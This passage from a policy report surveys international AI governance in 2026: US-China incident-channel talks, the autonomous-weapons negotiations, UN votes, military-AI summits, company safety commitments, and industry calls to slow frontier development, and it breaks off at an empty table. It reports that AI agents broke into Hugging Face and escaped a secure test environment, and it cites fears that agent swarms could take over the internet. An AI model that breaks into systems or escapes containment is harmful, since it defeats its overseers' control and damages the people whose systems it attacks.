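The United States and China have been negotiating with each other while they disagree at the UN. An earlier attempt, a May 2024 meeting in Geneva that concentrated on military uses of AI, went badly. The United States sent technical experts led by a White House official, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch.

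Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry described this as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, though it was only the first under the current American administration.

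After their Washington summit ended on 25 September, the United States and China confirmed a broader agreement to set up a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents, discuss risks and benefits, and hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

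The mechanism was still a plan six weeks later. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent, speaking in New York on 10 November, described a future channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents. He said the dialogue would also cover assessing advanced models before release and keeping them under human oversight. If the talks cover testing before release, they will go further than anything the two countries have agreed at the UN.

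Bessent's proposal resembles what AI companies had asked for, but it covers only alerts between two countries. At the Security Council meeting, the day before Trump and Xi met at the White House, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and eventually build a global alert system. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and for fast, accurate reporting of incidents.

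Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, warned the Council that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling powerful AI. He said that when his company tried to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed American models blocked its requests, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead. This is one case, but it complicates any agreement that treats open models mainly as a risk.

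An incident channel is attractive mainly because it can work without trust on most other matters. Neither side has to open its models to inspection or slow its development. But each must recognise an incident and decide that telling a rival is worth the embarrassment. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that governments needed a common definition of an AI incident. Without one, the two countries could disagree about whether a warning was due.

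Each government also needs officials who can judge what happened. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that an agreement between leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action. In the United States, for example, Bessent's Treasury leads the talks, but the government's centre for testing AI models belongs to NIST, the standards agency. Tanner and colleagues note that a June 2026 executive order on frontier models gave NIST only a consultative role.

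### The record side by side

The matrix below compares the five countries. "Not confirmed" means that the public reports described above leave the country's position open.

| Initiative | United States | China | Russia | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles (2019) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Adheres | No | No | Adheres | No |
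| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Not a member in 2021; leaving at the end of 2026 | Member | Member | Member | Member |
| G7 code for developers (2023) | Author | No | No | Author | No |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited | Host | Endorsed |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signed, not ratified | Not eligible to sign | Not eligible to sign | Signed, not ratified | Not eligible to sign |
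| Paris declaration (2025) | Refused | Endorsed | No | Refused | Endorsed |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not confirmed | Endorsed | Host |
| Vote on the UN Panel's members (February 2026) | Against | Did not oppose | Did not oppose | Did not oppose | Did not oppose |
| Russian draft at the UN (November 2026) | Against | Not confirmed | Sponsor | Against | Not confirmed |
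| Pax Silica (2025) | Founder | No | No | Member | Member |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | Opposed | Founder | Not confirmed | No | Not confirmed |

The last two rows raise the question of whether a country may belong to both coalitions. At the June summit, Landau attacked the Chinese project by name and urged partners to "dispel the myth" of global AI governance developing there or at the UN. Neither IANS nor Tanner and colleagues, in their accounts of the summit, report a warning that members of Pax Silica must stay out of the Chinese organisation. American diplomats may have given such a warning privately or on another occasion.

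The United States could discourage double membership without a formal rule. It controls exports of the most advanced chips, and Pax Silica offers faster trade to trusted partners. A government that depends on those chips and that trade could reasonably worry about how the United States would view its signing an agreement in Shanghai.

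## Where do the major powers stand on rules for military AI?

Hardly any of the civilian agreements apply to armed forces. The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 does. The UN Panel and Dialogue are limited to non-military AI. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that companies sell, or governments use, "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The reasons given in its preamble are that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law, including the law of war, is a better framework for decisions about lethal force.

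The word "exclusively" matters because much AI is general-purpose. The exemption depends on the use, so a company that sells the same image-recognition system to a police force and an army must follow the Act for the police sale but not for the army sale.

Governments discuss military AI mainly in talks under a 1980 weapons convention, in the UN General Assembly and at a series of summits. None has yet produced a binding treaty on military AI.

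### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can add protocols to it that ban or restrict particular weapons. They have agreed on five, the latest in 2003. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites UN guidance that defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. This definition covers a drone that finds and attacks a tank by itself, but not one that a soldier steers onto the tank.

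The parties took up lethal autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met informally for three years before a formal group of government experts took over. In 2023 the parties asked that group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group could therefore draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

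The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any one of them can block what the other 127 want. A party that objects has little reason to compromise early, because the others offer better concessions as the deadline approaches.

Even so, support for a treaty grew during 2026. At the start of the March session, just over 40 states wanted to begin negotiations on the group's draft. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, more than 70 did by the end of the week, after a group of African states joined them. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among the supporters, just over half of the CCW's membership.

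In September the experts adopted their final report by consensus. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) said the report defined the weapons and was a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. However, a definition reached by consensus may be narrow, which would leave all other autonomous weapons unregulated. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records an earlier argument about this risk. Austria warned that a low-quality definition, adopted just to reach consensus, could damage the discussions for decades. The United States replied that the group could have both quality and consensus.

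### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Review Conference, which decides what its expert group does next, met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. In October, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a compromise of 15 days of negotiations in each of two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

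Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold describes what happened next to Schialer's proposal.

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
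| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

A protocol is binding on the states that ratify it, but an instrument can be almost anything, including a list of voluntary guidelines. By two in the morning, the majority had therefore given up the main point, a commitment to binding rules. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both terms were removed. The experts will now meet in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only afterwards whether the result should be binding, and that decision will also require consensus.

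Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Much of the drafting took place in private, and some details in Løvold's account are second-hand, such as the report that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. But the main facts do not depend on Løvold's account. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes a softened agreement without a commitment to binding rules, and reports that advocacy groups blamed Russia most.

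Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward, given that consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The conference also fell short of UN Secretary-General António Guterres's goal of beginning treaty negotiations by the end of 2026.

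Autonomous weapons are a poor example of technology outpacing diplomacy. Governments started discussing them in 2013, and activists say armed forces have still used drones that strike independently in only a few cases. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, blamed the speed of technology, telling Associated Press that "diplomats are very slow", but diplomats had a long head start and lost it because of a rule that lets one state block the rest.

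### Is the existing law of war enough?

Russia argues that international humanitarian law, the law of war, already governs autonomous weapons. According to JURIST, Russia also asked in an earlier working paper that the talks balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms to new treaty prohibitions.

Their legal argument has some force. Existing law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. These duties apply to any weapon, so a commander who releases a drone that cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier may well break the law even without a new treaty.

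Treaty supporters answer that these rules were written on the assumption that a person would judge each attack. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike or when. If it kills civilians, it may be unclear whether the commander, the manufacturer or nobody is responsible. The ICRC wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

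The treaty side has the better of this argument, I think it is fair to conclude, on precision more than on principle.

Existing law sets no specific limits on practical matters such as how long a weapon may search for targets unattended or how large an area it may search. Voluntary guidelines could set these limits, but states would not be legally bound to follow them.

China's position lies between the two camps. It has told the expert group that it could accept a ban on a narrow class of weapons, limited to those that nobody can stop once launched. Under such a ban, most of the systems armies are likely to want would probably remain legal. India has argued that a treaty would be premature.

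### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so its votes show how few states oppose a resolution. Its resolutions on these subjects are non-binding recommendations. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, votes on each text before the full Assembly does.

| Text and vote | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
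| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
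| Military AI in general, Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

Vote totals on autonomous weapons barely changed in four years, but the committee's requests became stronger. The United Nations recorded that the committee asked for a report on governments' views in 2023. The 2024 text set up talks in New York open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. By October 2026 the committee was calling on CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".

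The word "instrument" leaves the legal form open in the latest vote too, so the 163 governments in favour did not necessarily support a treaty. During the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, which is still a majority of UN members, but a much smaller one.

The United States voted for the texts on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but against them in 2025 and 2026. It made the same switch on military AI in general, where the 2025 resolution did little more than arrange three days of informal discussion in Geneva. The American delegation objected that the text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association. The administration makes almost the same argument against the UN's civilian bodies.

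China abstained in the votes on autonomous weapons in 2023 and December 2025, but it neither opposed nor abstained on the general text on military AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists these votes. India voted against the first text on autonomous weapons but neither opposed nor abstained in 2025.

### AI in nuclear command

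The nuclear text divided governments much more. In it, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. One danger is that false or corrupted data could cause an AI system to give wrong information to the people deciding whether to launch.

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that all nine either opposed it or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan abstained. The paper's explanation is that nuclear-armed states do not want anyone to set conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

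That explanation fits the record better than opposition to human control. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. The Assembly's demand covered more than the Biden–Xi statement because it included the systems that carry warnings and orders as well as the decision to launch. A government could sincerely promise that a president will make the final decision and still want AI to help analyse the warning data.

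### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Governments that attend can endorse a non-binding document. Support grew at the second summit and fell at the third.

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
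| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No |

Eighty-five countries attended the meeting in A Coruña, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The 35 that signed on the day accepted 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. RSIS counted 40 endorsements later that month. The list of 45 endorsers in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which Spain's foreign ministry published, does not include the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

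People involved in the summit offered several reasons for the low number, according to the Reuters report that Dawn published. Some governments hesitated to sign joint agreements while relations between the United States and Europe were so uncertain. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said that others were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will not accept them.

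These reasons explain the hesitation of smaller allies better than they explain the American and Chinese decisions. The document was not especially demanding. An expert commission set up through the summits had made five core recommendations, but RSIS found only two of them in the text. The missing three were a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

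The American absence is odd because the United States had promoted similar ideas. It launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the 2023 summit in The Hague. Endorsing states promised to check that new systems are legal, train the people who use them, test them thoroughly and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. An early version included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but the final text did not. Nearly sixty states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

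The declaration now has little influence. It creates no legal duties, and it depended on American leadership that has since weakened. The Trump administration voted against the UN's general text on military AI and did not endorse the A Coruña document, although both include much of what the declaration covers.

The summits may not continue, since the A Coruña meeting ended without naming a next host. RSIS suggests that any fourth summit should help governments carry out the existing principles rather than produce another document. The 45 endorsers would be a reasonable group to start with, since they include three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan) and two large producers of military drones (Ukraine and Türkiye).

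## Which AI companies have stayed out of voluntary commitments?

The A Coruña declaration was open only to governments, but since 2024 governments and industry bodies have written several sets of voluntary commitments for companies. Five large American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon) have joined all the main international commitments. Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly called xAI) have joined only some, and four leading Chinese developers appear to have joined none.

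### What companies promise

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, including the Chinese developer Zhipu and an institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later. Each promised to decide what level of risk from its models would be intolerable and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. According to Longterm Wiki, signatories had until the February 2025 Paris summit to publish their frameworks. The promise not to develop a model is the strongest in any of these texts, but each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it.

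The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few that make the most advanced models. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it must demonstrate compliance by other means.

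The OECD's framework for the G7's Hiroshima code is a questionnaire in which companies describe how they carry out the code's 11 actions. The OECD publishes their answers in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that a company has answered every question, that its links work and that it is based in an eligible jurisdiction, but not whether its answers are true.

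Companies promised less at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that they agreed to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on jobs and other matters. They also pledged to evaluate models in more languages and local contexts, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. That could expose safeguards that work in English but fail elsewhere. Neither pledge requires a company to hold back an unsafe model.

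China has its own industry commitments, published in December 2024 by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed body. The first 17 signatories included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their work. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the text sets no point at which a company would stop developing a model, which makes it closer to a list of good practices.

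### Who has joined

The table covers 13 developers and the four international sets of commitments. The Seoul column follows the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last updated on 7 February 2025. The EU column uses the Commission's list as of 9 September 2026, and the Hiroshima column uses the OECD list as of 30 November 2026. The New Delhi column is less reliable because it relies on The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy that names eleven participants and may have missed some.

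| Company | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU code (2025) | Hiroshima report | New Delhi commitments (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Yes | Safety and security chapter only | No | Not named |
| Mistral (France) | Yes | Yes | No | Not named |
| Zhipu (China) | Yes | No | No | Not named |
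| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent (China) | No | No | No | Not named |

The number of participants in a framework is a poor guide to how well it covers frontier AI. The OECD had published 60 Hiroshima reports by the end of November, 35 of them in 2026. The organisations that submitted them include the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school in South Korea. Ten of the 2026 reports came from French organisations, but Mistral, France's best-known model developer, has never submitted one. Amazon filed a report in October 2025 and has not updated it, although the OECD encourages annual updates.

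Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 signatories to the EU code on the first day, and the September 2026 list has 21, plus xAI. Only smaller firms had dropped off, and neither Meta nor xAI had changed its position.

The Chinese companies may be absent for several reasons. They may not be eligible to file a Hiroshima report, since the OECD accepts reports only from certain jurisdictions. Britain and South Korea decided whom to approach before the Seoul summit, when DeepSeek and Moonshot were much less prominent than now. None of these companies has given a well-known public reason for staying out of the EU code. Treating every blank entry as a refusal would repeat the mistake people made with the 118 countries.

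### Why Meta and xAI held back

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the AI Act required. He also pointed to a letter in which dozens of large European companies had asked the Commission to delay the Act.

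Part of this objection is fair, because a voluntary code meant to help companies obey a law shouldn't add duties that legislators left out. But Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Google made criticisms similar to Meta's, publicly warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, but it still signed. Meta may have judged the legal risk differently, or it may have wanted to oppose the code openly while the American government was accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

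xAI divided the code into parts it liked and parts it didn't. It said that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the code would badly harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. This is an unusual choice, because the safety chapter has the most demanding procedures. A likely explanation is that copyright rules affect what data a company can train on, which matters to every model it makes.

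Judging by its record, Meta seems to object more to commitments with legal consequences than to public promises in general. It joined at Seoul and New Delhi, where no regulator can use a company's signature against it. But this doesn't explain why Meta has not filed a report under the Hiroshima framework, which also has no legal force.

### Have signatories kept their promises?

Signing a voluntary commitment does not guarantee that a company will act on it, and gaps between commitments and conduct appeared early. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The institute has since evaluated many frontier systems,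 so at least some of the delay was temporary.

The most systematic audit is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers an older set of eight commitments, which 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024 on subjects such as outside testing, security and marking AI-generated content. It scored the companies against detailed criteria for each commitment and gave credit only for behaviour they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

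The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights, since a company with strong security may prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. But the audit shows that outsiders could not tell whether most signatories had kept this promise, and a public commitment is much less useful to a government or a customer if nobody can check it.

The frameworks that companies promised at Seoul have also done poorly in outside assessments. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. Twenty companies had made the promise, and neither Mistral nor Zhipu was among the twelve. The 65 criteria came from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores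 ranged from 8% to 35%.

The scoring standard is demanding, and no company had promised to meet it. But a company could have reached 52% by combining the best practices already present in the twelve frameworks, so much of the shortfall was in measures that at least one competitor had already found practical. Most companies had not set numerical limits on acceptable risk or specified which capabilities would make them pause development. Both omissions weaken the central Seoul promise, because nobody can tell whether a company should have stopped if it never specified the conditions for stopping.

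A written framework may also differ from what employees do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their policies, conduct and disclosure. In its December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba a D-minus. Meta, xAI and Zhipu had made the Seoul commitments and DeepSeek and Alibaba had not, so signing made almost no difference to the grade in the lower half of the ranking. The grades are partly subjective and cover only eight companies, but signing is evidently a weak predictor of how well a developer manages risk.

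### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

During 2026, several developers went beyond promises about testing and began saying that the industry should move more slowly. In June, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with an accelerator and no brake (Quartz, 2026). The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and for government powers to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

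OpenAI's leaders became more receptive after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

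Amodei made a more urgent appeal on 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI. He wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman and Musk endorsed the appeal within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed publicly the same day.

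The firm commitments were much narrower than the headlines suggested. Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, so they could monitor its safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI said it would do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which did not commit his company to anything. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI named a maximum rate of progress, a date for slowing down or a model it would hold back under the plan.

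Altman said that slowing down would still mean rapid progress, but less rapid than it could be, because of safety work. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted national testing requirements, rules for reporting incidents and shared ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. On this account the slowdown is a side effect of safety work, and it would be very hard for an outsider to tell whether it had happened. METR's November figures on time horizons show no sign of a slowdown, although two months is too soon to expect much.

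Amodei's essay ranked possible agreements between governments by difficulty. The easiest was a narrow ban like the one he later proposed to the Security Council. A harder one would have the United States and its rivals test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his argument that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

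This was a change of emphasis from an essay earlier in the year, in which Amodei argued that authoritarian countries would continue if democracies stopped, and that he saw no way to persuade them to stop. The two positions are consistent if a modest speed limit is much easier to negotiate than a halt, but he has not shown how either side would verify the other's compliance.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown on 16 September, even though his chief scientist had signed the July statement. He argued that companies already have good reasons to build safe models, including "significant liability" for harm, and that each can set its own pace. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking competitors to do the same. He also urged companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement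 (ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026)). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia took a similar view, saying that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026)).

Zuckerberg's argument about liability is reasonable for ordinary harms but weaker for the disaster Amodei described. A smaller developer can lose only what it owns, which could be less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Victims would also need to prove which company's model caused the harm.

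### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's appeal, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. Their main evidence is the series of public endorsements on 12 September.

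The complaint also cites the July statement, whose signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers object to companies agreeing among themselves, which they call a "shortcut" around individual accountability. They do not object if a company slows its own work, asks Congress for regulation or seeks an exemption from antitrust law.

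Amodei had anticipated the difficulty, and his essay asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

Altman is probably right about outside evaluators, because each company can admit them without making an agreement with a competitor. An agreement among leading developers to limit the rate of progress, which Amodei hopes for, is legally much riskier. American courts have been unsympathetic to competitors who restrict competition for the sake of safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

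The subscribers must show that the companies made an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors does not prove one. Public replies such as "Dario is right" are somewhat stronger evidence, but they read more like shared opinions than promises to restrict output. The subscribers may also struggle to show that they lost anything, because no company has said which model it would delay.

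Even an unsuccessful suit can discourage cooperation, since lawyers will advise executives to say less to each other. It also gives companies that prefer to act alone a useful argument. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, notes that Zuckerberg's argument for leaving safety to competition and liability closely matches the plaintiffs' case against four rivals of Meta, which is not a defendant.

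A government waiver would remove most of the legal risk, but President Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI and called efforts to limit it part of a "conspiracy".

### Why companies want common rules but hesitate to move first

Critics see self-interest behind these appeals. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Strict rules do tend to favour companies that can afford to comply, and a company that already tests its models extensively loses less when a law requires testing. This gives Anthropic a reason to want regulation, but it doesn't show that the regulation would be bad or that Amodei's fears are insincere.

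A company can also want a rule for everyone and sincerely believe that it should not follow the rule alone. Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how well the first developer does in each case, where higher is better.

| First developer's choice | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the first developer does better by racing (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by slowing. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow down doesn't help, because each developer still gains by breaking it. A law with a penalty worth more than one point would solve the problem, because slowing would then be the better choice whatever the rival does. Amodei made a similar argument in an essay that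 Lockwood quotes, writing that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to work on the risks of autonomous AI, and that "the only solution is legislation".

But the result depends on the payoffs. If racing is dangerous enough to harm the winner too, racing while the rival slows might be worth only 2 instead of 4. A developer that thinks its rival will slow with probability p can then expect 3p from slowing and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from racing, so slowing is better whenever p is above one half. Companies would then slow without a penalty if they had good reason to believe their rivals would too, and outside evaluators with access to each company's work could provide that reason.

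Developers' behaviour in 2026 fits neither version neatly. OpenAI said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, and Fortune reported in late September that it was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped another secure test environment. Meta delayed Muse. A company can move first, as Zuckerberg says, at least for a few months and after a safety scare. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that Pachocki hoped such voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies had a shared set of safety standards. But delaying one product is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting slower progress for years, particularly for companies preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic was moving towards a stock market listing in September, while OpenAI said it would not list that year as it continued its safety work.

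Trust also becomes harder to sustain as the number of competitors grows. If a developer has five rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is 0.8^5, or about 33%, which is below the 50% that the second version of the game requires. The actual chance in late 2026 was probably lower, because Meta was opposed and the leading Chinese developers were outside the discussion.

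## What happens when the largest AI powers and developers stay outside?

An agreement binds only its members, so what it can achieve depends partly on how much of the world's AI they control. Computing power is the easiest part of this to measure. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%, according to the United Nations Panel. A treaty that every country except the United States joined would cover a quarter of that computing power. If China also stayed out, the treaty would cover a tenth, even with all the other 191 UN members in it.

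### How much an agreement would cover

Other measures give a similar result for the United States but a less certain one for China.

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else | Coverage without the US | Coverage without China | Coverage without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
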